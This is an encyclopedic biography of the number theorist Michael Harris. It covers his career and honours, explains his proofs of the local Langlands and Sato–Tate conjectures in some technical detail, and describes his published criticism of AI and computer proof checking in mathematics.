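# Michael Harris: number theorist and critic of AI in mathematics

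## Education, posts in Brandeis, Paris and New York, and honours

Michael Harris (born 1954) is an American number theorist and a professor at Columbia University in New York, and was previously a professor in Paris. He is best known for proving the local Langlands conjecture for GL(n), the group of invertible n-by-n matrices, with Richard Taylor, and the Sato–Tate conjecture with Taylor and several others. Since 2021 he has also written a newsletter, *Silicon Reckoner*, in which he criticizes the way AI is entering mathematics. In 2026 he and fifteen others wrote the Leiden Declaration, a statement of values and recommendations on the subject.

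Harris's views on AI and on what proofs are for get a hearing largely because he has spent his working life in one of the most technical parts of mathematics and still does research there. In *Articles*, he lists 105 research papers and manuscripts, beginning in 1979 and including one that the *Annals of Mathematics*, among the most selective journals in the subject, has accepted but not yet printed.

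### From Philadelphia to Columbia

Harris grew up in Kingsessing, a neighbourhood of Philadelphia, according to the National Academy of Sciences. He took his BA at Princeton in 1973 and his PhD at Harvard in 1977, under the number theorist Barry Mazur. His thesis was about Iwasawa theory, which studies how arithmetic quantities, such as the supply of rational solutions to a cubic equation, grow along an infinite tower of ever larger number systems. Harris studied towers whose symmetries do not commute, meaning that the order in which one applies them matters. One can describe these symmetries with matrices of p-adic numbers, where two numbers are close if a high power of the prime p divides their difference.

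In his thesis, Harris assumed that Iwasawa's test for when certain algebraic objects are "torsion" (roughly, small) carries over to the noncommutative case, but P. N. Balister and Susan Howson found counterexamples. Harris (2000), in *Correction to p-adic Representations Arising from Descent on Abelian Varieties*, wrote that he had known about the errors for some time and was publishing a correction because John Coates and his students were reviving the subject. He gave new and simpler proofs of two of the main theorems, but had to give up his examples from elliptic curves (curves defined by certain cubic equations in two unknowns).

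Harris has been similarly open about later mistakes. His *Publication List* notes errors that he or others have found in his papers, and marks a 1980 article as retracted. Jordan Ellenberg found a fatal flaw in the article's main argument, and Ardakov and Wadsley later showed that its main result is false for a whole class of p-adic groups. This record seems relevant to his later public arguments about whether computers should check proofs.

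Harris went from Harvard to Brandeis University, near Boston, as an assistant professor in 1977. He became associate professor in 1982 and full professor in 1989. In 1994 he moved to Université Paris 7, later renamed Paris Diderot and now part of Université Paris Cité, and in 2013 he joined Columbia. Sources differ on when his Paris post ended, probably because the two jobs overlapped. His own CV, in Academia Europaea's *Michael Harris*, lists him as professor in Paris until 2014. He kept the title of emeritus professor there, and the American Philosophical Society's *APS Elects New Members for 2025* (2025) lists it beside his Columbia post.

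In Paris, Harris directed the automorphic forms project of the Institut de Mathématiques de Jussieu from 2001 to 2007, and he was a member of the Institut Universitaire de France from 2001 to 2011. His doctoral students include Laurent Fargues and Gaëtan Chenevier, who both went on to work on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems central to Harris's own research. Harris and Chenevier published a paper together in 2013.

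He held visiting posts at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton (autumn 1983 and spring 2011), Harvard (2004), Columbia (2008), Oxford (2009) and the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques outside Paris (2016 to 2018). The Helix Center's *Michael Harris* also lists visiting posts at Bethlehem University in Palestine and the Steklov Institute in Moscow.

### Special values and coherent cohomology

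Harris had a substantial reputation before the theorems that made him famous. It rested on his work on a question about the values of L-functions. An L-function multiplies together one factor for each prime number, which combines arithmetic data into a single analytic function. The simplest is the Riemann zeta function, whose value at 2 is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. Euler found that this sum equals π²/6, the product of a rational number, 1/6, and a transcendental factor, π².

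Number theorists expect the same pattern far more generally. At certain whole numbers, the value of an L-function should be an algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients) times a "period", a number obtained by integrating over a geometric shape. From 1981, Harris proved results of this type for L-functions of automorphic forms, which are functions with a very large group of symmetries. A well-known 1991 paper with Stephen Kudla concerns an L-function made from three automorphic forms. Harris also proved some of the relations between periods that Goro Shimura had conjectured.

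One difficulty in this programme is that separating the algebraic part of a value from the period requires knowing what it means for an automorphic form to be algebraic. For holomorphic forms, which behave well in complex analysis, the answer comes from geometry, because they are defined on Shimura varieties, highly symmetric spaces that can be described by equations with algebraic coefficients. The answer was much less clear for the many automorphic forms that are not holomorphic.

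Harris looked for non-holomorphic forms in coherent cohomology, a series of vector spaces that geometers attach to a space and number by degree. Degree zero contains the holomorphic forms, and the higher degrees contain many of the non-holomorphic ones. The whole series inherits its algebraic structure from the equations of the space, so algebraicity can be defined for these non-holomorphic forms too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Michael H. Harris* credits him with starting the arithmetic use of this higher cohomology.

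The work also had consequences that Harris did not foresee, as he recounted in a 2021 talk, *Galois representations and torsion cohomology*. At a conference in Ann Arbor in 1988, Laurent Clozel was about to announce a plan for attaching Galois representations (ways of writing symmetries of the solutions of equations as matrices) to a wide new class of automorphic forms. He meant to find these representations on the boundary of a larger Shimura variety, the part added at infinity to make the space compact. Harris had been thinking about that boundary, and told Clozel that the Galois symmetries there looked too simple to be the ones Langlands had predicted. Robert Kottwitz agreed, and Clozel shelved the plan.

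Harris then spent several years working out the boundary in detail with Steven Zucker. He also met Taylor in Ann Arbor, and their first joint paper, with David Soudry, came out in 1993.

In the winter of 2011, on a walk in the woods at the Institute for Advanced Study, Taylor suggested to Harris that they could get round the obstacle by approximating the boundary classes p-adically with better-behaved automorphic forms. They carried this out with Kai-Wen Lan and Jack Thorne. Harris described his own contribution as "essentially nil, beyond my (much) earlier work with Zucker". That is surely modest, since the new argument needed the calculations on the boundary. He also conceded that Peter Scholze's methods had soon made most of the paper's laborious constructions unnecessary.

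### Prizes, lectures and academies

Harris's first major prize was the Sophie Germain prize, which France's Académie des sciences awards each year for fundamental research in mathematics. The Académie's list of winners and Harris's CV date it to 2006, but the National Academy of Sciences gives 2007. The citation praises his work on special values and coherent cohomology before mentioning local Langlands, his "most famous" result.

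In 2007 he and Taylor shared the Clay Research Award. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Michael Harris*, the award was for their work on Galois representations, some of it with Clozel and Nick Shepherd-Barron, which led to a proof of the Sato–Tate conjecture for a large class of elliptic curves.

Two years later, the Institut de France (2009) awarded Harris his richest prize, the 300,000-euro scientific grand prize of the Simone and Cino del Duca Foundation, for his research on automorphic and Galois representations. Magdalen College, Oxford, where he was then a visiting fellow, described the award as going to him and his research group (*Professor Michael Harris awarded the 2009 Simone et Cino del Duca Prize*, 2009).

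Harris has twice received the honour of an invitation to lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which meets every four years. He spoke in Beijing in 2002 on the local Langlands correspondence and in Seoul in 2014 on the Galois representations attached to automorphic forms.

Between those lectures he won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council for a project on the "arithmetic of automorphic motives". The project ran from 2012 to 2017 according to his CV, though Harris gives 2018 as the end date in *Courses at Université Paris 7-Paris-Diderot*. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes the work with Lan, Taylor and Thorne as the project's most important result.

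Late in his career, Harris was elected to Academia Europaea (2016), the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2019) and the National Academy of Sciences (2022). The American Academy's entry on him begins with the two famous theorems, while the National Academy's devotes more space to Shimura varieties and how they connect different approaches to number theory.

The American Philosophical Society, the oldest learned society in North America, elected Harris on 25 April 2025. By then his public writing had become part of his reputation. Columbia News' *Two Faculty Members Elected to American Philosophical Society* (2025) described his number theory in the same paragraph as his newsletter and his 2015 book *Mathematics without Apologies*, which had won a PROSE award from the Association of American Publishers.

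### The idea of the Langlands program

Both of Harris's best-known theorems belong to the Langlands program, and a small example shows the main idea. The equation x³ − x − 1 = 0 has three roots, and its Galois group, the group of symmetries of the solutions, consists of the six ways of permuting them. These permutations behave exactly like the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, so each can be written as a 2-by-2 matrix, which gives a Galois representation.

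The solutions modulo a prime p are the numbers x from 0 to p − 1 for which p divides x³ − x − 1. There are none for p = 2 or 3, one for p = 5 (x = 2) and three for p = 59 (x = 4, 13 and 42). Every prime except 23 corresponds to a type of symmetry: the identity if there are three solutions, a reflection if there is one, and a rotation by a third of a turn if there are none. The trace of the matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is always the number of solutions minus one, so it is 2, 0 or −1 in these three cases.

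Next, forget the equation and multiply out an infinite product:

q(1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³)… × (1 − q²³)(1 − q⁴⁶)(1 − q⁶⁹)… = q − q² − q³ + q⁶ + q⁸ − …

This is an automorphic form. Its definition doesn't involve cubic equations, yet for every prime p other than 23, the coefficient of qᵖ equals the trace from the previous paragraph, which is −1 for 2 and 3, 0 for 5, and 2 for 59. Each list of numbers gives an L-function with one factor for each prime, and the two L-functions are the same.

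In the 1960s Robert Langlands proposed that such matches hold generally, with n-dimensional Galois representations corresponding to automorphic forms for GL(n). Mathematicians look for these matches mainly in the cohomology of Shimura varieties, where Galois groups and matrix groups both act and one can see which of their representations occur together. The general conjecture, that every Galois representation arising from geometry has an automorphic partner, is much harder and, according to the final report on Harris's European grant, was likely to remain unproved for decades.

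The program also has a local version, which concentrates on a single prime p and replaces the rational numbers with the p-adic numbers. For p = 5, the numbers 1 and 626 are close together because they differ by 5⁴. Equations over the p-adic numbers also have Galois groups, which are considerably simpler than the Galois group of all equations over the rationals. Instead of automorphic forms, mathematicians study the ways GL(n), now with p-adic entries, can act on vector spaces, usually infinite-dimensional ones. The local Langlands conjecture is that these actions match the n-dimensional Galois representations.

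## The proofs of the local Langlands and Sato–Tate conjectures

The elliptic curve y² + y = x³ − x² is a convenient example for both theorems. Modulo 5 it has four solutions, (0, 0), (0, 4), (1, 0) and (1, 4), and number theorists add a point at infinity to make five. They write a₅ = 5 + 1 − 5 = 1 for the difference between p + 1 and the number of points. As with the cubic equation above, the numbers a_p also turn up in an infinite product:

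q(1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)²… × (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)²(1 − q³³)²… = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + …

For every prime p, the coefficient of qᵖ is aₚ. Modulo 11 the curve crosses itself at the point (8, 5), so 11 is a bad prime, and it is the curve's only one.

The number a₅ is the trace of a 2-by-2 matrix. The Galois group over the 5-adic numbers acts on the cohomology of the curve, and the matrix describes the action of the group's most important element, Frobenius, which modulo 5 raises numbers to the fifth power. The matrix has trace 1 and determinant 5, so its eigenvalues are the roots of X² − X + 5, which are (1 ± i√19)/2. The local Langlands correspondence converts these two numbers into a representation of GL(2).

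### What the local correspondence preserves

Let K be the field of p-adic numbers or a finite extension of it. The correspondence pairs the irreducible representations of GL(n, K) with the n-dimensional representations of the Weil group of K, which consists of the Galois symmetries that act on the finite field attached to K as a whole-number power of Frobenius. Both collections are infinite, so a bijection alone would mean little. Milne (2002), reviewing the book in which Harris and Taylor published their proof, wrote that the pairing must also be compatible with determinants, duals and multiplication by one-dimensional representations, and must preserve L-factors and epsilon factors.

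An L-factor is the contribution of one prime to an L-function. For the example at 5, it is 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ + 5 · 5⁻²ˢ), which contains the same information as the polynomial X² − X + 5. The functional equation relates the values of an L-function at s and 1 − s, which differ by a multiplier. Each prime contributes one epsilon factor to that multiplier. The L-factors and epsilon factors must also agree for pairs of representations, one of GL(n) and one of GL(m). Guy Henniart showed that at most one family of bijections can satisfy this condition.

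For n = 1 the conjecture is local class field theory, which mathematicians had established by the 1930s. GL(1, K) is the multiplicative group of K, which is isomorphic to the largest commutative quotient of the Weil group, so GL(1, K) and the Weil group have the same one-dimensional representations.

The example at 5 is an easy case of n = 2. Since 5 is a good prime, the representation is unramified, which means that the inertia group, made up of the symmetries with no visible effect modulo 5, acts trivially. The eigenvalues α and β of Frobenius therefore determine the representation. Class field theory turns α into a function on the nonzero 5-adic numbers that sends 5ᵏu to αᵏ whenever 5 does not divide u, and does the same for β. Applying these functions to the two diagonal entries of an upper triangular matrix gives a representation of the triangular matrices, which a standard construction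 called induction extends to GL(2). Harris gave the recipe for any n in *On the Local Langlands Correspondence*. The matching representation is the one piece of the induced representation with a nonzero vector fixed by every invertible matrix over the p-adic integers.

In ramified cases inertia acts nontrivially, and there is no such recipe. The hardest representations of GL(n, K) are the supercuspidal ones, which induction from smaller groups cannot produce. Joseph Bernstein and Andrei Zelevinsky had reduced the conjecture to matching these with the irreducible representations of the Weil group. Harris noted that although the p-adic Galois group has a simple structure, its n-dimensional representations are far from fully understood, at least when p divides n.

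Mathematicians had settled some cases before Harris and Taylor. According to *Langlands Program and Ramanujan Conjecture* (2018), Philip Kutzko proved the conjecture for GL(2) and Henniart for GL(3), while Gérard Laumon, Michael Rapoport and Ulrich Stuhler proved it for every n over function fields, the analogues of p-adic fields built from power series over a finite field. Henniart had also shown, for every n, that both sides of the correspondence have the same finite number of representations if one fixes the conductor, a measure of how ramified a representation is, and ignores unramified twists, but this result does not determine how to match them.

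### Counting points on a degenerating variety

Harris and Taylor looked for the pairing in the cohomology of Shimura varieties. For n = 2 one can use modular curves. The example is the modular curve X₁(11), whose points, apart from a few at infinity, correspond to elliptic curves with a chosen point of order 11. Pierre Deligne and Henri Carayol had treated the case n = 2 by studying modular curves and related curves at primes where these curves degenerate.

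For general n, Harris and Taylor chose a number field F whose completion at one of its primes, w, is K. From a division algebra over F they built a Shimura variety of dimension n − 1, whose points correspond to higher-dimensional analogues of elliptic curves with extra structure, including a labelling of points of finite order. Labelling points of order p, p², p³ and so on gives a tower of varieties, and GL(n, K) acts on the cohomology of the whole tower. Clozel and Kottwitz had already found Galois representations in this cohomology and identified them at most good primes. But labelling points of p-power order makes the variety degenerate at w, the one prime that matters for K.

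In *The Local Langlands Correspondence*, notes from a course he gave with Henniart in Paris, Harris (2000) explained how to deal with the degeneration. The degenerate variety divides into strata, one for each dimension from 0 to n − 1. For modular curves, the zero-dimensional stratum is the finite set of "supersingular" elliptic curves and the one-dimensional stratum is the rest. Near any point, the shape of the variety depends only on the deformations of a formal group, a group law written as power series. The difference between the cohomology of the smooth variety and that of its degeneration therefore comes from local pieces, called vanishing cycles, which are the same at every point of a stratum.

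Harris and Taylor combined these pieces by counting points. Lefschetz's fixed-point formula gives the number of points a map fixes as an alternating sum of the map's traces on cohomology. For Frobenius on the example modulo 5, the traces in degrees 0, 1 and 2 are 1, a₅ = 1 and 5, so the formula gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5, the number of points we started with. Robert Kottwitz had counted points this way on Shimura varieties at good primes. Harris and Taylor did it one stratum at a time, weighting each fixed point by its vanishing cycles, and compared the totals with the Arthur–Selberg trace formula, which computes the same traces from automorphic forms.

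The comparison showed that, after "semisimplification" (breaking a representation into its irreducible parts), the Galois representation at w depends only on K and on the part of the automorphic form at w. This gives a map from representations of GL(n, K) to representations of the Weil group. To check the epsilon factors, they used a 1998 paper in which Harris had produced enough automorphic forms whose Galois representations have a known functional equation. Henniart's count then implied that the map was a bijection.

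Milne called the proof of the main theorem a "tour de force". He doubted that any one mathematician knew the proofs of all the results it relies on, and remarked in a footnote that, despite the heavy machinery, Harris and Taylor "only just scrape through".

### The proofs of Henniart and Scholze

Henniart found a much simpler proof several months after Harris and Taylor circulated their manuscript. He used Shimura varieties only at primes of good reduction, so he needed neither strata nor vanishing cycles. As Harris explained in his survey, Henniart saw that for the special automorphic forms of the 1998 paper, the global functional equation and his own earlier theorems force the Galois representation at w to depend only on local data. His argument proves the conjecture as stated, but it doesn't give the explicit space in which Harris and Taylor realized the correspondence, or their result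 on how the local and global correspondences fit together.

Both proofs need Henniart's count. Scholze (2010), in *The Local Langlands correspondence for GL_n over p-adic fields*, managed without it, in work that was his master's thesis according to *On the work of Peter Scholze* (2019). For many elements τ of the Weil group and test functions h, he used the geometry of p-divisible groups, a wider class than the formal groups of Harris and Taylor, to construct a function f on GL(n, K). The representation σ that corresponds to π is then, up to a standard twist, the only one satisfying

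trace of f on π = (trace of τ on σ) × (trace of h on π)

for all these τ and h. This pins down the correspondence without mentioning epsilon factors. Scholze also arranged matters so that he could take the difficult parts of the point count directly from Kottwitz.

To prove that the map is a bijection, Scholze had to rule out supercuspidal representations that stay supercuspidal however far one enlarges K. Such representations would have no counterpart on the Galois side, because any representation of the Weil group becomes unramified over a large enough field, apart from some extra data that Scholze could ignore. Henniart had excluded them as a consequence of his count. Scholze instead excluded them geometrically, then deduced the bijection. *Incorrigible Representations* (2018) outlines a similar argument over function fields that, under one hypothesis, avoids counting points on these varieties.

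Scholze's proof still depends on Harris's work. It partly follows the global strategy of the 2001 book, and its last step, checking the epsilon factors, uses the method of Harris's 1998 paper and another of Henniart's. In his survey, Harris had listed a purely local proof as the first open problem, and Scholze's proof is not purely local either.

### The Sato–Tate distribution

Harris and Taylor came to the local Langlands conjecture while trying to extend the method behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to higher dimensions. They "got sidetracked", Harris wrote in a recollection printed in *Reciprocity in the Langlands program since Fermat's Last Theorem* (Calegari, 2021). The original project eventually led them to the Sato–Tate conjecture, which describes how a_p varies with the prime p for a single elliptic curve.

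Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that a_p always lies between −2√p and 2√p. *La conjecture de Sato–Tate* (Carayol 2007) can therefore define an angle θ_p between 0 and π by a_p = 2√p cos θ_p. In the example, θ₅ is about 77 degrees, and θ₂ is exactly 135 degrees because a₂ = −2. In the early 1960s Mikio Sato and John Tate independently conjectured that the angles have density (2/π) sin² θ if the curve has no complex multiplication. Complex multiplication is a kind of extra symmetry, which the example lacks. Under this density, angles near 90 degrees, where a_p is small, should be the most common.

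For instance, |a_p| ≤ √p means that θ_p lies between π/3 and 2π/3. Integrating the density over that interval gives 1/3 + √3/(2π), or about 61% of primes, compared with 33% if the angles were uniform. In the example, the inequality holds for 16 of the 24 good primes below 100. The conjecture would suggest about 15, and uniform angles would give 8, but 24 primes are too few to prove anything.

The conjecture follows if, for every m ≥ 1, the average of sin((m + 1)θ_p)/sin θ_p over the primes up to x tends to zero as x grows. If Frobenius has eigenvalues α and β, its mth symmetric power is a matrix of size m + 1 with eigenvalues αᵐ, αᵐ⁻¹β, …, βᵐ, and sin((m + 1)θ_p)/sin θ_p is the trace of this matrix after it is scaled so that each eigenvalue has absolute value 1. For p = 5 and m = 2, the eigenvalues are α², 5 and β², which add up to −4, and dividing by 5 gives sin 3θ₅/sin θ₅ = −0.8. For m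 = 2, the condition is that a_p²/p averages 1, whereas it would average 2 if the angles were uniformly distributed.

Each symmetric power has its own L-function. The argument is similar to the one for the prime number theorem, which follows from the fact that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros on the edge of the region where its series converges. *Lecture on Langlands Functoriality Conjecture* (2009) applies a theorem of Serre's to show that the averages tend to zero if each symmetric power L-function extends to the line Re(s) = 1 + m/2 and has no zeros or poles there. Langlands had observed that this would follow if every symmetric power were automorphic, that is, if it matched an automorphic form for GL(m + 1). In 2002 mathematicians knew this only up to m = 4.

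### Potential automorphy and the Calabi–Yau family

Taylor found that a weaker property, potential automorphy, is enough. A Galois representation is potentially automorphic if it becomes automorphic over some number field larger than the rational numbers, here a totally real one. A theorem of Richard Brauer then lets us write the original L-function as a quotient of products of automorphic L-functions over intermediate fields. This quotient can have unwanted poles, but not on the edge of the critical strip, because automorphic L-functions do not vanish there.

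Proving potential automorphy requires a lifting theorem of the kind Wiles and Taylor had proved in dimension two. Under suitable conditions, if a representation agrees modulo a prime l with an automorphic one, it is automorphic itself. The difficulty is to find that automorphic partner, and the solution uses a second prime, l′:

1. Find a variety whose cohomology agrees modulo l with the symmetric power, and modulo l′ with a representation already known to be automorphic.
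2. Apply the lifting theorem at l′, which makes the cohomology of the variety automorphic.
3. Apply it again at l, where the variety now serves as the automorphic partner for the symmetric power.

Wiles had switched between 3 and 5 in the same manner, using elliptic curves. In n dimensions one needs a family of varieties with n-dimensional pieces of cohomology of the right type. Harris, Shepherd-Barron and Taylor (2009), in *A family of Calabi-Yau varieties and potential automorphy*, used

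X₀ⁿ⁺¹ + X₁ⁿ⁺¹ + … + Xₙⁿ⁺¹ = (n + 1) t X₀X₁…Xₙ,

where each value of t gives one variety. For n = 2 these are elliptic curves. For the third symmetric power of the example, n is 4 and they are three-dimensional Calabi–Yau varieties familiar to physicists from string theory. As t moves around loops, the cohomology undergoes almost every transformation that its structure allows. This makes the space of suitable values of t connected, and a theorem of Laurent Moret-Bailly's then provides a suitable t in some totally real field. It does not provide a rational one, so the conclusion is only potential automorphy.

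The method works directly for odd m, where the dimension m + 1 is even. The even symmetric powers come from multiplying two odd ones and decomposing the product.

### Who proved what

Harris recalls in Calegari's survey that in 1995 he asked Taylor to help him learn the new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by collaborating on a higher-dimensional version. They had an early manuscript, but it "had no punch line". Clozel read it and suggested aiming for Sato–Tate, which seemed hopeless to Harris.

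In Paris in 2000, Harris told Taylor about a plan to apply potential automorphy to two-dimensional representations. In a conversation of about twenty minutes, Taylor asked why they shouldn't apply it directly to the symmetric powers, and Harris replied that they would need a family of varieties with a short list of properties. A well-known geometer told Harris that he knew of no such family, but Shepherd-Barron immediately suggested the right one to Taylor. Nicholas Katz then told them that Bernard Dwork had studied this family, and explained where to find the facts they needed. Within a week or two they were missing only one lemma, but they worked on that lemma for the next five years.

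Clozel, Harris and Taylor proved the lifting theorem in *Automorphy for some l-adic lifts of automorphic mod l Galois representations* (2008), but only for representations that ramify no more than their reductions modulo l require. This was not enough for Sato–Tate, since Moret-Bailly's theorem controls ramification at only finitely many places. To go further, they needed to generalize a lemma of Yasutaka Ihara's about congruences between automorphic forms, but they could only state the generalization as a conjecture. In the autumn of 2005 they released a proof of Sato–Tate that depended on this conjecture.

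Taylor (2008), in *Automorphy for some l-adic lifts of automorphic mod l Galois representations. II*, removed the restriction without proving the lemma. At a difficult prime, he compared two lifting problems. In the first, which he wanted to solve, a certain inertia matrix has characteristic polynomial (X − 1)ⁿ. In the second, the polynomial has n distinct roots, all roots of unity congruent to 1 modulo l, so the two polynomials are the same modulo l. The solutions of the second problem form a single connected piece, which a technique of Mark Kisin's can handle, and Taylor used the agreement modulo l to transfer the result to the first. Harris (2006), in *Modularité de représentations galoisiennes et conjecture de Sato-Tate*, dated this last step to March 2006. The generalized lemma was still unproved when Calegari wrote in 2021.

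The 2006 proof needed three papers. Clozel, Harris and Taylor proved most of the lifting theorem, Taylor alone completed it, and Harris, Shepherd-Barron and Taylor supplied the family and deduced Sato–Tate. Over the rational numbers, their theorem covered curves with "multiplicative reduction" at some prime, meaning that modulo that prime the curve crosses itself without forming a cusp. The example is covered because it has multiplicative reduction at 11. The curve y² = x³ + x² + x + 1 is not, because its only bad prime is 2 and its reduction there is of another type.

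Barnet-Lamb, Geraghty, Harris and Taylor removed this restriction in *A Family of Calabi–Yau Varieties and Potential Automorphy II* (2011). They proved the Sato–Tate conjecture for every elliptic curve over the rationals without complex multiplication, and for a much larger class of automorphic forms, including the product q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴…, whose coefficients Ramanujan had studied.

The restriction had come from the Shimura varieties of the 2001 book, which yield Galois representations only for automorphic forms of a special type at some prime. Sug Woo Shin, and separately a group that included Chenevier, Clozel, Harris and Jean-Pierre Labesse, had since constructed the missing representations, using Laumon and Ngô Bảo Châu's proof of the "fundamental lemma". Barnet-Lamb and colleagues also credited Geraghty's extension of the lifting theorem, further study of the Calabi–Yau family,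 and Harris's trick of adjusting a representation by multiplying it with a simpler one. They wrote that, given these results, the paper was "relatively routine".

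## From a book about mathematicians to a newsletter about AI

Harris was already writing about machine proof in 2007, in an essay called *Do Androids Prove Theorems in Their Sleep?* Much of it concerns a dream in which the mathematician Robert Thomason's dead friend, Tom Trobaugh, told him how to finish a proof in K-theory, a subject between algebra and geometry. Trobaugh said that certain objects defined on part of a space extend to the whole space. Thomason knew that they don't always, but Trobaugh insisted, so Thomason worked out exactly what stops them. This became the key step of the proof, and Thomason named Trobaugh as co-author of the long paper because of the dream.

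Harris told the literary theorist Arkady Plotnitsky why the story interested him (*Harris interviewed by Plotnitsky*, 2007). Logicians describe a proof as a list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Harris thought this account led inevitably to androids replacing mathematicians. His android is an imaginary theorem prover that calculates how far each possible step would leave it from its goal. It would return to an abandoned path only after calculating that every other path was worse, whereas Thomason returned to his because he saw it differently.

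When Plotnitsky asked whether androids and human mathematicians must therefore think differently, Harris declined to make "such a strong claim" because "time could prove me wrong". He allowed that an android with enough resources could create K-theory. His caution was wise, because the language models that now prove theorems learn from vast amounts of human writing and are not much like the android he imagined. The essay became a chapter of Thales + Friends' *Circles Disturbed*, a collection on mathematics and narrative.

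### Pleasure as a justification

*Mathematics without Apologies* (2015) is about mathematicians, but it contains the idea behind much of Harris's later criticism of AI. Its title refers to *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), in which G. H. Hardy defended pure mathematics for its beauty and was glad that it was useless. Harris asks why anyone does pure mathematics and finds the usual answers unconvincing. He thinks it dishonest to pretend that applications motivate the research. As Jim Holt noted in The New York Review of Books (2015), Harris believes that when mathematicians talk about beauty, they really mean pleasure. He also thinks that philosophers who worry about the ultimate truth of "Mathematics", with a capital M, have invented their own subject and neglected what mathematicians do.

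Harris's own answer is that mathematicians do mathematics because they enjoy it. He calls mathematics a "relaxed field", an activity free of the normal pressure to make money or be productive. He says the public should pay for it because the public interest, if it means anything, includes making work a source of pleasure for as many people as possible.

The number theorist Avner Ash recommended the book in *Harvard Magazine* and found "rarely a dull moment" in it. Holt enjoyed it too, but thought Harris was unfair to philosophers, since mathematicians such as David Hilbert had founded the main schools of thought about mathematical truth. Mark Hunacek (2015), in his review *Mathematics without Apologies*, complained about the opaque prose and the pages on which Harris lists his achievements and the research centres that invite him.

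The computer scientist Ernest Davis was harsher. In *Review of Mathematics without Apologies* he asked why, if the aim is to increase the pleasure people take in their work, a government should spend money on algebraic number theory rather than on better conditions for migrant workers or people who pack boxes for Amazon. Pleasure also doesn't distinguish mathematics from history or philosophy, yet in 2015 the mathematics division of the US National Science Foundation had a budget of $224 million, while the entire National Endowment for the Humanities had $167.5 million. Davis seems right that Harris's argument can't justify this difference. It explains why people want to be mathematicians, but not why society should pay for so many of them, and that question is more pressing now that machines can prove theorems.

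### From Fermat to *Silicon Reckoner*

In 2017 Harris heard two logicians suggest ways to improve the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Both said some of their colleagues were surprised that number theorists weren't interested. One of the logicians, a computer scientist, hoped to see the proof formalized, or rewritten in a precise computer language so that software can check every step. Harris replied in 2019 with *Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced*, published in Quanta Magazine.

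His main example was a group of ten mathematicians who met in Princeton in 2016 and extended the link between elliptic curves and modular forms to a new setting. He argued that if they were asked to write out Andrew Wiles's proof as a sequence of logical steps, they would produce ten different versions. Each would leave out some details, but each mathematician would be right to call their own version Wiles's proof. Harris concluded that the proof is the start of an "open-ended dialogue" rather than any single list of statements. His own work on the Sato–Tate conjecture continued that dialogue by extending Wiles's method to higher dimensions. Proofs still need checking, though, because ten people can build on the same mistake. Wiles's first version had a gap, which he and Taylor took about a year to repair.

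Harris next asked who would decide whether mathematicians must use proof checkers. In a January 2021 talk, *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, he recalled that professional typists once prepared mathematical manuscripts. Their jobs have disappeared, and mathematicians now typeset their own papers with the software LaTeX. Publishers seem to have made that decision, and the leaders of the profession went along. Harris suggested that formal proofs could become compulsory in the same way. Machines would then do the painstaking part of refereeing, and perhaps nobody but the author would need to understand a proof.

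He started *Silicon Reckoner* later that year to write about what he calls the mechanization of mathematics, the use of computers to check, find or replace human proofs. In the opening post he made it a rule not to predict the future or declare that something "is not mathematics", and to present the positions he most disagreed with "in their strongest form". He also connected the newsletter to his book, writing that unless people can find a reason other than usefulness to value human mathematics, those who make such decisions will declare his vocation obsolete.

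Harris's main claim in the post is that asking whether mechanization will make mathematics better is "literally nonsensical". If the changes are as radical as their supporters expect, the word "mathematics" will mean something different afterwards, and mathematicians will have different goals. The Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh similarly writes in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* that mechanical reasoning will change what mathematics is. "Nonsensical" still seems too strong. Standards of proof have changed before, and in his 2021 talk Harris said that anyone who prefers the nineteenth-century proof that the derivative of sine is cosine to the eighteenth-century one should explain why. That demand is fair, but it assumes that one can compare mathematics before and after such a change.

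Harris ended the post by recalling that four of his fellow mathematics students had died by suicide by the time he finished his PhD. He asked those who predict the end of human mathematics to take more care about the despair they might cause, and said this was the one thing he wanted readers to remember.

He soon wrote as much about institutions as about proofs. The New York Times article *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* (2023) described his worry that research mathematics has different values from the technology and defence industries. He had noted that a workshop on AI and mathematical reasoning at the US National Academies included a speaker from Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor for the military and intelligence agencies. His article *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values* (2024), in a special issue of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, criticized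 his colleagues for failing, in Thoreau's phrase, to "live deliberately" by planning a mechanical future while ignoring the wider public debate about technology.

AI was the official theme of the January 2025 Joint Mathematics Meetings, the main annual gathering of American mathematicians, as Harris noted in Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*. He gave a talk at the meetings titled "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?", a question he had asked about LaTeX four years earlier.

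In June 2026 he brought these arguments together for a general audience in *Knowledge Collapse*, an essay for Boston Review. The title comes from an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which relying too much on AI agents can eventually destroy all human knowledge. Harris saw a more immediate danger to mathematics in plausible AI-generated papers, which were arriving faster than referees could check them.

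### Understanding, correctness and the dispute with Hales

The essay's central argument starts from the premise that mathematicians want to understand things. Harris found the word "understand" in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals from his department that year. He adds that understanding has to be freely available to count as mathematics, so the subject only makes sense as a "gift economy". But a proof checker tests only whether each line follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. A proof can therefore pass without anyone understanding why the theorem is true, and mathematics made up of such proofs would have lost its purpose.

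Mathematicians had this argument long before modern AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing time to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Hardly anyone doubted the result, but the British mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that a proof should give us personal understanding, which is impossible if part of it is "hidden away in a box".

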